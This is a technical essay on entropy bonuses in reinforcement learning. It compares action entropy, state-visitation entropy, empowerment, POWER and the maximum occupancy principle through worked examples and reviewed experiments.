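The last action entropy is a range because many stationary policies produce the same visits. At the upper end, the agent chooses uniformly among the eight inner states and then between the two outer ones, which gives 3 bits and 1 bit alternately, or 2 bits on average. At the lower end, each outer state leads to four inner states of its own, and those always lead to the other outer state, which gives 2 bits and 0 bits alternately. A policy without memory can't go lower, because each outer state accounts for half of the moves to inner states and so must lead to at least four of them. Adding even a tiny weight on action entropy selects the policy at the upper end.

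The best policies under the three objectives differ by only 0.14 bits of state entropy here, because the agent is never more than one step from an outer state. Grytskyy and colleagues also simulated an environment where the agent can stay away from the states with few actions. In this environment, a 3 × 3 room opens onto a corridor one cell wide. The agent can stay put or move to any adjacent cell, including diagonally, so it has nine actions in the centre of the room but only three in the middle of the corridor.

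Each agent ran for 25,000 steps, with α varied from 1 to 10 across agents and β = 10/α. Agents with a high weight on action entropy stayed in the room, while those with a high weight on state entropy split their time more evenly between the room and the corridor. The share of time spent in the corridor fell smoothly as α rose, for corridors of various lengths.

The eigenvector equation gives the size of this effect when only action entropy counts. The room alone has λ = (1 + √2)², or 5.83, and attaching a corridor can only raise λ. Along the corridor, ψ falls by a factor of at least 4.6 from one cell to the next, so the time the agent spends in each cell falls by a factor of at least 21. The agent would spend less than 1/9,000 as much time in the fourth cell as in the first.

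This avoidance depends on walls removing actions. If the walls only blocked moves, the uniform policy would maximize both entropies, as it does on the 3 × 3 grid.

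## Choosing an entropy bonus for a learning agent and measuring its effect

The methods above need a list of states and their transition probabilities, which an agent doesn't have when it learns to walk or to find its way through a maze from images. It has to estimate its bonus from experience, and nobody can compute the best possible policy for comparison, so the choice between bonuses rests on experiments. In mazes that are hard to explore, experiments clearly show that a bonus for state-visitation entropy improves coverage, but the evidence that it also increases reward is much weaker.

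### Measuring coverage directly

The effect of an entropy bonus should be measured from the states the agent visits, not from the policy's own entropy. On the ring of 100 states, two agents with exactly the same action entropy took 638 and 43,758 steps to visit every state. To measure visitation, one can freeze the policy, run it for a fixed number of steps, and count the visits to each state, dividing continuous states into cells. These counts give the number of distinct cells visited and the entropy of the visit shares. It helps to compute this entropy both within each run and over all runs together, because an agent can cover everything across all runs but very little in any one.

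An agent can visit many distinct cells while the entropy of its visits stays low. Suppose it spends 99% of its time in one cell and divides the rest evenly among 99 others. After 100,000 steps it has almost certainly visited all 100 cells, but the entropy of its visits is only 0.15 bits, the same as for an even spread over 1.1 cells.

Hazan and colleagues used such counts to test their Frank-Wolfe method on three standard simulations. Two of these are MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and Pendulum, a swinging rod with a weak motor. Two numbers describe the state in each, and the paper divides them into a 10 × 9 grid for MountainCar and an 8 × 8 grid for Pendulum. The comparison agent chose its actions at random. Without a reward, maximizing action entropy means acting at random, so the test compares the two objectives fairly directly. The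 entropy of the learned mixture's visits rose from round to round, and the agents learned to reach the accessible states within a few rounds.

The third simulation, a four-legged robot called Ant, has a state of 29 numbers. Hazan and colleagues kept the robot's x and y position, compressed the other 27 numbers into 5, and divided the result into 16² × 15⁵ cells, or about 194 million. Each evaluation lasted 100,000 steps, so it could reach at most about one cell in 1,900. The entropy of the counts could therefore not exceed log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, while an even spread over all the cells would have an entropy of 27.5 bits. On a grid this fine, a robot could also score well by moving its legs in new ways while staying in place. The paper's count of distinct x-y positions is more convincing. As policies were added to the mixture, the robot reached more positions in the same number of steps,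 averaged over 20 executions.

Soft actor-critic also trains each new policy in the Ant experiment to seek out rarely visited cells. An agent that uses soft actor-critic may therefore still be pursuing state-visitation entropy, depending on its reward. The experiments aimed to reduce the divergence from the uniform distribution to the agent's visits, which calls for a reward proportional to 1/d(s) rather than −log d(s). A cell that the agent visits a tenth as often as another then earns ten times as much, whereas −log d(s) would add only 2.3 to its reward.

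### What each bonus costs to estimate

The action bonus −log π(a|s) takes almost no extra computation, because the agent has already computed the probability of its action to choose it. The other bonuses require the agent to learn something about its environment.

| Bonus | What the agent must estimate | Data it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | Nothing beyond its own action probabilities | Any recorded step |
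| Action entropy corrected for redundancy | Which action led from one state to the next | Recorded steps, reweighted as the policy changes |
| State-visitation entropy | How often the current policy visits each state | Usually new runs after nearly every policy change |
| Entropy of future visits | Where the agent will go after a given state and action | Recorded steps |

The usual estimator of state-visitation entropy in continuous environments uses nearest neighbours, so a state gets a larger bonus when the recorded states closest to it are far away. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren et al., 2025) gives the error of this estimate as proportional to n^(−1/D), where n is the number of runs and D is the number of state dimensions. The error for action entropy and for reward is proportional to n^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes 4 times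 as many runs for action entropy and 2^D times as many for state-visitation entropy, which is 4 times for a position on a flat surface (D = 2) and 128 times for seven numbers like those that summarize Ant (D = 7). Designers often avoid this problem by measuring only a few features of the state.

The bonus for future visits comes from Bolland and colleagues. For each state and action, the agent learns a distribution q over what it will visit from then on, with later steps discounted. This distribution obeys a recursion much like the one for values:

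q(z|s,a) = E[ (1 − γ) h(z|s',a') + γ q(z|s',a') ]

Here z is the feature of interest, such as the agent's position, and h gives the feature for each state and action. Each exact update shrinks the remaining error by a factor of γ. The agent can learn q from recorded steps instead of making new runs each time. The bonus is the entropy of q.

In the ring of four rooms at γ = 0.9, an agent that always takes the door earns 1.99 bits of this bonus at every step, and one that only presses buttons earns 0. At the fork where the agent stays on the branch it chooses, every future after the first move contains a single branch, so the bonus is 0 whatever the agent does. The bonus therefore doesn't reward choosing the branch by coin toss, even though doing so maximizes H(d). Bolland and colleagues prove that the average bonus is a lower bound on the entropy of the overall visits, up to an error term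 that depends on how typical the starting states are.

### Comparing bonuses inside the same agent

Baram and colleagues tested the effect of redundant actions in a building with four rooms. The agent starts in the bottom right corner and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the top left corner within 100 steps. It has one action each for up, down and left, and n copies of "right". With n = 35, a uniform policy goes right 92% and left less than 3% of the time.

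The paper compares soft actor-critic with a version that adds log q(a|s,s') to the usual bonus, where q is the learned estimate of the action's probability given the states before and after it. If the agent uses the 35 copies of the action for going right equally, q is 1/35 for each, which reduces the bonus for going right by 5.1 bits. Only one action moves the agent left, so q is 1 and the bonus for going left doesn't change. Away from the walls, the corrected bonus is highest when the agent goes in each direction a quarter of the time. Compared with the uniform policy, this lowers action entropy from 5.25 to 3.28 bits and raises transition entropy from 0.52 to 2 bits.

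As the number of copies grew, ordinary soft actor-critic stopped reaching the goal, while the corrected version still reached it. The correction also helped simulated robots that earned no reward until they had travelled a minimum distance. It made little difference when the robots were rewarded throughout for moving forward, because an agent can learn from such rewards without much exploration. A redundancy problem can therefore go unnoticed on a benchmark with frequent rewards.

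Bolland and colleagues compared action entropy, state-visitation entropy and the entropy of future visits by building all three into soft actor-critic. The agent sees an image of a small maze and can turn left, turn right, move forward or stand still. It earns a reward only at the goal. They measured the entropy of the agent's positions both across all runs and separately for each starting state.

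In several mazes, all three agents had similar visitation entropy over all runs and barely improved with training, mostly because each run started at a random position. An agent that starts in a random square and never moves has a perfectly even visitation distribution over many runs, so we can learn little about the policy from this measure in such a maze. In mazes that were harder to explore, plain soft actor-critic covered the positions poorly. The state-visitation bonus gave the highest entropy over all runs, and the future-visit bonus came close after much less training. Within individual runs, the future-visit bonus usually gave the highest entropy and plain soft actor-critic the lowest.

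Better coverage mostly did not lead to higher reward. The two more complex bonuses sped up learning in some mazes, but with the best settings for each method, Bolland and colleagues found no significant improvement in return. An earlier version of the work, *Off-Policy Maximum Entropy RL with Future State and Action Visitation Measures* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024), reported more favourable results. In two mazes, the future-visit bonus reliably led to some reward, while soft actor-critic did not. The state-visitation bonus also led to reward, usually slightly less than the future-visit bonus. The 2026 comparison is fairer, because the 2024 version compared soft actor-critic with bonuses built into a different base algorithm, so the agents differed in more than the bonus. The 2024 experiments also found that exploration policies with nearly the same visit entropy could earn very different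 returns, so even a direct measure of coverage is a poor predictor of reward.

### Obstacles that appear after training

Broad coverage can help an agent if the environment changes. Ashlag and colleagues trained agents to cross an empty 8 × 8 grid from the top left to the bottom right, then tested them after altering the grid. They compared agents with no bonus, with an action-entropy bonus, and with both an action-entropy and a state-visitation bonus. They gave each bonus the largest weight that reduced performance on the original task by less than 5%. They trained each type of agent with 25 different random seeds and tested each policy for 200 episodes.

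| Change after training | Result |
|---|---|
| One large wall in a random place | The agents with the state bonus did much better than the others |
| Seven small obstacles scattered at random | Both bonuses helped, with a slight advantage for action entropy alone |
| The goal moves to a random square | Action entropy helped, and adding the state bonus helped considerably more |

The same pattern appeared in Pusher, where a robot arm pushes a puck to a goal. The state bonus was based on the puck's position, so an agent could not earn it just by moving the arm. When the experimenters placed an obstacle on the usual path, the agents trained with this bonus often pushed the puck around it. The agents with only the action bonus varied their movements around a single path, and the obstacle blocked all of these variations.

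The agents with the state bonus also had an action bonus, so either bonus could have helped them. To separate the effects, Ashlag and colleagues took a policy trained with both bonuses and trained it for another two million steps with only the state bonus. Its action entropy dropped significantly, but it kept its reward and state-visitation entropy, and it coped with the obstacle about as well as before. This is good evidence that the benefit came from the variety of paths.

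The paper supports this reading with a proof that each entropy bonus is equivalent to preparing for an adversary who can change the rewards by a limited amount. With action entropy, the worst such adversary lowers the reward for the actions that the agent favours in each state. With state-visitation entropy, the adversary lowers the reward in the states that the agent visits most, so the agent benefits from having other routes.

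Neither bonus protects against every kind of change to the environment. If all states give the same reward, no change to the transitions can reduce the agent's total reward, yet an entropy bonus still scores some policies higher than others. A bonus that ignores the rewards therefore cannot exactly represent the worst case for altered transitions.

An entropy bonus can also expose an agent to rare disasters. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 2.02 in 99% of cases and −100 in the other 1%. Their average rewards are almost equal, at 1 and 0.9998, so an agent with an entropy bonus of any ordinary weight takes the dangerous action almost half the time. Ashlag and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that the loss in the worst cases can be arbitrarily large.

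How much the state bonus helps also depends on how many runs the agent uses for each entropy estimate. In Pusher, the bonus helped less when each estimate used only a few runs, and it could do worse than action entropy alone. Performance on the original task barely changed, so an experimenter who tested only that task would not have noticed the difference.

Ashlag and colleagues explain part of this with a 2 × 6 grid that has a reward only at the goal. If the agent estimates entropy from one run at a time, the bonus favours a single long route that visits as many squares as possible. Suppose the start and the goal are at opposite ends of the top row. A zigzag through all 12 squares has an entropy of 3.58 bits. An agent that chooses with equal probability between going straight along the top row and going around by the bottom row has an average single-run entropy of 2.79 bits, but 3.51 bits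 when many runs are pooled.

The zigzag has the higher entropy by either estimate, but the difference is 0.79 bits with single runs and only 0.08 with pooled runs. The coin-tosser reaches the goal sooner, which at γ = 0.9 gives it 0.22 more discounted reward. The zigzag is therefore the better choice only if the bonus per bit of entropy exceeds about 0.28 when entropy is estimated from single runs, or about 2.8 when it is estimated from pooled runs. If an obstacle later blocks any one square between the start and the goal, the zigzagging agent never arrives, while the coin-tosser still arrives half the time.

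### What the action bonus is good for

Ashlag et al. and Bolland et al. both kept an action-entropy bonus in their state-entropy agents. Training was unstable without it. This is perhaps the best practical argument for action entropy, since both groups were trying to improve on it.

A case with two actions shows one way in which the bonus helps. Suppose a policy gives probability p to the better action, whose reward is 0.1 higher, and learns by adjusting the log-odds of p. The slope of the objective is then

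p(1 − p) × [0.1 + α log((1 − p)/p)]

If p has fallen to 0.001 and there is no bonus, the slope is almost zero, and the agent takes a very long time to correct its mistake. With α = 0.1, the slope is about eight times as steep. However, the agent then never settles fully on the better action. At the optimum for this α, it still takes the worse one 27% of the time, so designers usually lower α as training goes on.

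Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, list exploration, smoother optimization and robustness to disturbances among the main advantages that researchers claim for the action bonus. The grid with scattered obstacles supports the robustness claim, at least for small disturbances that an agent can get around by varying its next few moves.

Small random variations around a good path can also help improve it. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends small amounts of noise when a policy is already good or the reward guides it well, because exploration should then stay near successful behavior. It found that gradually reducing the noise during training generally improved performance and made results less variable. Once a policy is good, a bonus for visiting the whole environment would distract the agent from refining it.

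### When the action bonus works against the task

Yu and colleagues separate two uses of entropy that soft actor-critic combines. One encourages the agent to act randomly in its current state. The other counts entropy in later states as reward, which encourages the agent to seek states where it can act randomly. They argue that the first use provides most of the benefit and the second causes most of the problems.

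In one demonstration of the problem, an agent moves along a chain of five positions. It starts at the left end and loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode finishes. Its action is a number between −1 and 1. Values below 0.8 move it left, and the rest move it right. With α = 0.2, choosing actions uniformly earns a bonus of 0.2 × log 2, or about 0.14 per step. This exceeds the 0.05 penalty, so the agent gains by never finishing.

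Even if the agent avoided the exit completely, by choosing uniformly among the actions that lead left, it would gain a net 0.07 per step. To head straight for the exit, it has to choose actions from the top tenth of the range. The entropy of a continuous choice can be negative, and here it is at most log 0.2, or about −1.6, so the bonus becomes a penalty of at least 0.32 per step.

In nine training runs with this fixed α, soft actor-critic made hardly any progress. When the algorithm could adjust α, it eventually learned to finish, but more slowly than two modified versions, SACLite and SACZero. SACLite still encourages random choices in the current state but does not count future entropy as reward. SACZero subtracts the running average from the entropy reward. When Yu and colleagues changed the task so that the episode no longer ended at the exit, all three versions learned it equally well.

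A simulated two-legged robot had a similar problem. It earned reward for walking forward and lost 100 points if it fell, which also ended the episode. After about a million steps of training with soft actor-critic, the robot began doing the splits and staying on the ground, so that the episode lasted as long as possible and it kept collecting the entropy bonus. It was still doing this at two million steps, when the bonus had become very small.

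SACLite did about as well as soft actor-critic or better across 26 control tasks. The two were nearly equal on four standard walking and running tasks, but soft actor-critic did much worse on two robot-arm tasks. Episodes in those two tasks always run to a time limit, so early termination cannot fully explain the gap. SACLite also remained robust in a small test that added an obstacle to a navigation task after training. It scored an average of 9.68, compared with 9.46 for soft actor-critic.

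At the fork with four useless buttons on the right branch, an agent that counts future entropy goes right almost every time and has a state-visitation entropy of 0.47 bits. SACLite would value both branches equally, so it would choose each half the time and reach the maximum of 1.37 bits.

An entropy bonus can also cause problems in tasks that require precision. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) trained a simulated four-rotor drone to follow a path. Soft actor-critic learned quickly with a simplified model of flight but always failed with a more realistic one. PPO, a widely used algorithm without the maximum-entropy objective, learned to fly with the realistic model from the same starting point. The researchers argue that in such tasks only a narrow range of actions works at critical moments, and that after a mistake all actions are about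 equally bad, so the agent can act randomly and collect the entropy bonus.

They reduce this to a choice between two states. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. An agent that acts correctly earns 2 more in the good state. In the bad state, however, it can spread its choices over all the actions, which adds log 10, or about 2.3, to its entropy. With α = 1, the bad state therefore has the higher soft value.

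The exact softmax policy chooses the bad state slightly over 57% of the time. Soft actor-critic did worse. Its policy was a bell curve, and training moved the peak to the middle of the actions that lead to the bad state. PPO learned to choose the good state. The failure depends on the entropy weight α. At α = 0.8, the extra entropy is worth only 1.84, so the softmax policy chooses the good state more often.

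More data would not fix this, because the misleading policy is the best one for the objective. Zhang and colleagues prove that such traps can exist in any environment with continuous actions. Their construction inserts a new state after each possible move from a chosen state. Some actions in the new state continue as before, and the others lead to a dead end. By adjusting the share of each kind of action and the reward at the dead end, they can make any policy at the chosen state optimal for reward plus action entropy, without changing which policy earns the most reward. The theorem shows that traps are possible but not how often they occur in practice, so the quadrotor is better evidence that they matter.

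### Equal randomness, different distances

Many agents with continuous actions explore by adding random noise to their chosen actions. Two noise processes with the same spread at every step can move the agent very different distances, depending on how successive values are correlated. Engineers describe this correlation by colour. Noise with exponent β has power proportional to f^(−β) at frequency f. White noise (β = 0) is uncorrelated from one step to the next, pink noise (β = 1) changes more gradually, and red noise (β = 2) drifts slowly.

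*Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) illustrates the effect by generating random paths in a square 2,000 units wide. The paths from white noise stayed close to the centre and left much of the square unexplored. White noise works best in a smaller square, and red noise in a larger one. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that where the effects of actions add up over time, unrelated actions tend to undo earlier progress. The walker on the line avoided this by keeping its direction.

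*120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) uses a modified form of pink noise to widen a robot's coverage while it collects training data. Ordinary pink noise rarely produces extreme actions, so the method replaces each value with its cumulative probability, which is uniformly distributed. Each action, taken alone, is then as random as under a uniform policy, but neighbouring actions still resemble each other. A table of the robot's actions would show maximum entropy but not how far the robot had travelled. As with the walker, detecting the difference from a uniform policy requires measuring the entropy of each action given the previous ones.

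More correlated noise does not always improve learning. *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarizes two comparisons of noise colours. Eberhard and colleagues found pink noise a good choice for agents that learn from stored experience. Hollenstein and colleagues got the best results with β = 0.5, halfway between white and pink, for agents that learn only from runs of their current policy.

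### Entropy per token in language models

Reinforcement learning is also used in training language models. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The policy's entropy is usually averaged over tokens, and this average isn't necessarily a good measure of how varied the model's answers are.

Two tokens never lead to the same text, so there are no redundant actions in the strict sense. But many texts give the same answer. For a given question, the entropy of the whole response is the expected sum of its token entropies, and it splits into two parts:

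H(response) = H(answer) + H(response|answer)

The last term is the variety of wording for a given answer. Suppose one model always gives the same answer, phrased in one of 16 equally likely ways, and another gives one of two equally likely answers, each with fixed wording. If every response has 20 tokens, the first model has 0.2 bits of entropy per token, four times the second model's 0.05, even though its answer never varies.

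Low token entropy is more informative than high token entropy, because the answers cannot have more entropy than the whole response. At 0.02 bits per token, a response of 20 tokens has 0.4 bits of entropy, so the model must give one answer more than 90% of the time. High token entropy doesn't show whether the answers vary. To find out, one can sample many responses to the same question, group them by answer, and compute the entropy of the group sizes, as one would for an agent's visits to the cells of a grid.

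## Judging the claim that an entropy-maximizing agent keeps its options open

People often say that entropy-maximizing agents keep their options open. Keeping options open is different from covering many states. An agent can visit every room of a building and end up locked in the last one, or it can stay in a central hall, one step from every room, and never enter any of them. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* reported a popular version of the claim, that intelligent behavior emerges from an agent's effort to ensure its future freedom of action. Whether maximizing entropy keeps an agent's options open depends on which entropy it maximizes and on what counts as an option.

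### Four meanings of "options"

In the simplest sense, an agent's options are the action sequences of a given length that it can carry out from its current state. Two sequences count as separate options even if they lead to the same place. Options can also mean the states that the agent can reach, with each state counted once no matter how many ways there are to reach it.

Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions determine where it ends up. For n steps, it is

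E_n(s) = max over p(a₁…a_n) of I(A₁…A_n ; S_n), starting from s

Empowerment is the largest mutual information between a sequence of n actions and the state that follows it, over all ways of choosing the sequence at random. Kiefer (2025) notes in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that one interpretation of this objective is that agents "keep their options open". If moves are deterministic, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can be in after exactly n steps.

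POWER measures how useful a state is for a wide range of goals. Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, define it as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E_R[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

Here R is a random reward function, and V*_R(s) is the value of state s to an agent that acts optimally for R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next, and the factor in front converts the total to reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end, which is a state the agent can never leave, then has a POWER of 1/2. A state with exits to k different dead ends has a POWER of k/(k + 1), the expected value of the largest of k such numbers.

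Comparing a locked room with a small apartment shows how the four meanings differ. The locked room has eight buttons that do nothing. The apartment has three rooms with a door between each pair, and the agent has to go through a door at every step.

| Measure | Locked room, eight dead buttons | Apartment, two doors per room |
|---|---|---|
| Action sequences of ten steps | 1,073,741,824 | 1,024 |
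| States the agent can reach | 1 | 3 |
| One-step empowerment (bits) | 0 | 1 |
| POWER, as γ approaches 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Highest action entropy (bits) | 3 | 1 |
| Highest long-run state-visitation entropy (bits) | 0 | 1.58 |

The apartment's POWER is 0.625 because the best plan alternates between the two rooms with the highest rewards, which average 0.75 and 0.5. The locked room has more action sequences and higher action entropy than the apartment, but it scores lower on every other measure.

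Suppose the agent starts in a hall with one door to the locked room and one to the apartment. At γ = 0.9, an agent that maximizes action entropy almost always chooses the locked room, just as it chose the branch with four dead buttons at the fork. An agent that maximizes state-visitation entropy does better, but it still enters the locked room in a quarter of its runs, because it has to divide its time among four rooms, including that one.

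### The soft value as a count of action sequences

The locked room wins because of what the soft value measures. Suppose there is no reward or discount, α = 1, moves are deterministic, and T steps remain. Write s_a for the state that action a leads to. The soft Bellman equation is then

V_T(s) = log Σ_a exp V_{T−1}(s_a), with V_0 = 0

Writing N_T(s) for exp V_T(s) turns this into

N_T(s) = Σ_a N_{T−1}(s_a), with N_0 = 1

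This is the rule for counting action sequences, because the number of sequences of length T is the sum, over the possible first actions, of the number of ways to continue after each. So the soft value is the logarithm of the number of available action sequences. The best policy chooses each action in proportion to the number of sequences that begin with it, which makes all sequences equally likely.

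If every state offers k actions, every state has k^T action sequences of length T and a soft value of T log k, so the agent is indifferent between a city and a locked room. With discounting, the value is log k / (1 − γ), which is also the same in every state. Many standard environments offer the same actions in every state; the ProcGen games, for example, always offer 15. In such environments, action entropy gives the agent no reason to prefer one state over another, except to avoid ending the run.

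When there is a reward, each sequence has weight exp(R/α), where R is its total reward. If all sequences from a state earn the same total, doubling their number is worth α log 2, or about 0.69α, of extra reward. This gain is the same whether the extra sequences come from a second exit or from a second button that does nothing.

### When losing options also removes actions

The claim does hold for action entropy if losing options also removes actions or ends the run. Suppose an agent on a ledge has nine actions. One takes it over the edge, after which its only action is to stay where it is. The other eight lead to places where it always has nine safe actions. The softmax policy steps off the ledge with probability

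1 / (8 × 9^(γ/(1−γ)) + 1)

The chance of stepping off is 1 in 73 at γ = 0.5, 1 in 3.1 billion at γ = 0.9, and about 1 in 10⁹⁵ at γ = 0.99. An agent whose only goal is to act randomly therefore almost never steps off if it looks far enough ahead. But if the model gives the fallen agent nine actions that do nothing, the agent steps off one time in nine at every value of γ.

The entropy of continuous actions depends on their units. Suppose a robot has eight motors, each taking a command between −1 and 1. Its action entropy can reach 8 bits per step, so if a fall ends the run, the robot gains by staying upright. If the designer rescales the commands to lie between −0.4 and 0.4, with the same effects on the motors, the maximum becomes 8 × log₂ 0.8, or −2.6 bits. Each further step then lowers the total, while ending the run adds 0, so without a reward the robot does best by falling over at once.

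### The maximum occupancy principle

The most developed case for action entropy as a way of keeping options open comes from Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. Their maximum occupancy principle (MOP) says that agents act to occupy as much of the space of future paths as possible, and that food and other rewards are only means to that end. The agent maximizes

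E[ Σ_{t≥0} γ^t ( α H(A|s_t) + β H(S'|s_t, a_t) ) ]

The α term is action entropy, and the β term is environmental noise, the uncertainty about the next state once the action is known. Neither term measures the share of time spent in each state, although the word "occupancy" suggests it. This β is also different from the weight on H(S) in the earlier mixture of the two entropies. In a deterministic environment the noise term is zero. Most of the experiments set β = 0, and the paper acknowledges that this gives the usual maximum-entropy objective with all rewards set to zero.

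The paper supports the choice of entropy with a uniqueness proof. It assumes that the occupancy gained from a transition depends only on the transition's probability p, that rarer transitions gain more, that the gain varies smoothly with p, and that gains add up along a path. Only −k log p, with k positive, satisfies all four conditions. The proof is convincing if one accepts the conditions, but the first rules out measuring whether the agent has reached a new place, so an agent that keeps pressing one of eight buttons at random, with equal probability, gains 3 bits of occupancy at every step even if the buttons do nothing.

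The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. In one, the MOP agent lives in four connected rooms with a food source in a corner of each. It has up to nine moves, uses one unit of energy per step, and dies when its energy runs out. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared it with a random walker and with an agent rewarded for surviving, which also received a tiny reward for food. They had the rewarded agent choose 45% of its actions at random so that it would live about as long as the MOP agent.

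Over 50,000 steps, the MOP agent entered all four rooms, and it visited every location unless food provided very little energy. The rewarded agent spent most of its time near one food source, and the random walker died before getting far. When the MOP agent's energy was low, it headed for food and its actions hardly varied.

Other experiments gave similar results. A simulated mouse chased by a cat ran around an obstacle to draw the cat away from the food. It went clockwise about as often as counterclockwise, while an agent rewarded for survival went clockwise up to 90% of the time. A cart balancing a pole swung the pole widely without letting it fall. A four-legged robot, trained by soft actor-critic with no reward, learned to stay up and walk around. When it started far from food, it went straight to the food.

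These agents do preserve their ability to act, though nobody programmed them to seek food or avoid cats. They probably visit so many locations largely because they survive, since a well-fed agent that wanders for 50,000 steps has ample time to reach all 104. In the earlier 20-state chain, every state has two actions and nothing ends the run, so the same objective produces the uniform policy, which takes a million steps to reach the end.

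The results also depend on dead agents having only one action. In one test, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues replaced action entropy with H(A|s) − log |A(s)|, which compares the policy with a uniform choice among the actions available in s. The uniform policy then achieves the highest possible score, 0, in every state, dead or alive, and the agent died very quickly. In the main experiments, walls also remove actions, which gives the agent a reason to avoid walls. When the researchers gave every living state nine actions, the agent's behavior changed.

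Kiefer objects that death has zero entropy only because the modeller chose to represent it that way. In a more realistic model, a dying body breaks down and its entropy rises, so an agent that maximizes entropy should be attracted to death. The objection is strongest when β is positive, because the body's random decay can then count as state entropy. When β = 0, the decay doesn't count, but the agent still avoids death only because the modeller gave it fewer actions in that state.

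A positive β can also attract the agent to noise. In one version of the four-room experiment, every move in one room took the agent to a random neighbouring location. The time that agents with β = 0.3 spent in this room depended on γ. Far-sighted agents were more likely to avoid it because they could not reliably reach food from it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* gives a five-state example in which one action reveals an unknown fact and the other leads to one of two states at random. With α = β = 1, the best policy takes the random action with probability 2/3.

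### Having options and using them

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested agents that always moved to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment. In the four rooms, such an agent alternated between the middle of a room and the food source. With the cart, it kept the pole close to upright. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, an earlier paper, also found that empowerment favours unstable balance points and produces a small range of behaviour.

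*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extended the comparison to an agent that cannot see everything. Two opposite corners of a 5 × 5 grid may contain food, and the agent has to visit a corner to find out. MOP agents travelled between the two corners, going for food or exploring depending on their energy and their beliefs about the food. Empowerment agents mostly stayed near one corner, as did agents based on active inference, a theory in which an agent seeks informative observations and states it prefers.

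These experiments are good evidence that MOP produces more varied behavior, but an agent can have many options without behaving in varied ways. The empowerment agent, for example, stays in the middle of a room, where it can reach many places, but visits hardly any of them. If "keeping options open" means staying where many states are within reach, the empowerment agent does this better than the MOP agent, which moves around among the states it can reach.

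### Causal entropic forces

An older proposal from physics makes a similar claim without a policy. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, consider a system that random noise pushes around. For each starting state x, they define the causal path entropy S(x, τ) as the entropy of all the paths that the system might follow during the next τ seconds. They then add a force that pushes the system in the direction in which this entropy rises fastest:

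F(x) = T_c × gradient of S(x, τ)

The constant T_c sets the strength of the force. In simulations, the force pushed a particle to the middle of a box and made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. A disc knocked a smaller disc into a tube to free an object it could not reach directly. Two discs in separate compartments pulled on a string together to bring an object closer. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain each behavior by the variety of future paths it makes available.

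Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the force should be zero in these systems. If time advances in steps, the path entropy is the sum of the uncertainty added at each step, which depends only on the noise. In the published examples the noise is equally strong everywhere, so the path entropy is the same from every starting state and does not rise in any direction. This constant path entropy is the physical counterpart of the soft value T log k.

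In a corridor of 20 states, the entropic force on a walker depends on how the walls work. Suppose the walker goes left or right with equal probability and stays put when it hits an end wall. Every step adds 1 bit, even beside a wall, so the entropy of a T-step path is T bits from every starting state and the force is zero. If the walls instead remove the blocked move, the walker has only one move from an end state, and that step adds nothing. Paths that start in the middle then have more entropy than paths that start near a wall, so the force pushes the walker inwards.

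Kappen accepts that a force could arise if the walls absorbed the particle, but points out that the paper describes collisions with the walls as elastic. He also suggests that hidden variables might explain the results with the tool and the string, though not with the particle and the pole. Wissner-Gross and Freer do give zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region, so the force in their simulations may come from how they treat the boundary. If so, the simulations still show that path entropy can drive complex behavior, but the boundary is an essential part of the explanation.

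### State-visitation entropy and dead ends

State-visitation entropy is unaffected by buttons that do nothing, but it rewards the agent for spending time in every state, including states it can never leave. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* gives an extreme example with three states. The action "test" leads to the left end state in one possible world and to the right one in the other, so it reveals which world the agent is in, but within each world it always leads to the same place. Every optimal policy skips "test" and enters a random end state, which the agent can never leave.

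If the agent tests with probability p, its state-visitation entropy in either world is

h(γ) + γ h((1 + p)/2)

where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. For every γ between 0 and 1, this is highest at p = 0.

In this example, however, every policy ends in a dead end, so the agent loses no freedom that it could have kept. It does lose such freedom in a second example, where four rooms form a ring. Each room has six actions: one step clockwise, one step counterclockwise, and four one-way exits that each lead to a different dead end. This makes 16 dead ends and 20 states in all. The agent starts in a random room.

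By most measures, the agent has far more options on the ring than in a dead end. It can reach 20 states instead of 1, its one-step empowerment is 2.58 bits instead of 0, and its POWER is at least 0.94 instead of 0.5 as γ approaches 1. But if it stays on the ring, its state-visitation entropy is at most 2 bits. To reach the maximum of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, it must spend 5% of its time in each state, and therefore 80% in dead ends.

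In the long run, the agent can reach this maximum by entering a random dead end in four runs out of five and circling forever in the fifth. With a discount of γ = 0.99, a stationary policy that takes an exit about 4% of the time can reach it. The agent then loses nearly all its options after about 25 steps on average.

Measuring entropy within each run reverses the preference. In an endless run, circling scores 2 bits and a dead end scores 0, so the agent that maximizes many-run entropy averages 0.4 bits per run. If the run has a known length, the best plan is to circle for the first four fifths, which keeps the agent's options open until little time is left to use them, and then stay in one dead end for the last fifth. This divides the agent's time equally among five states and gives 2.32 bits.

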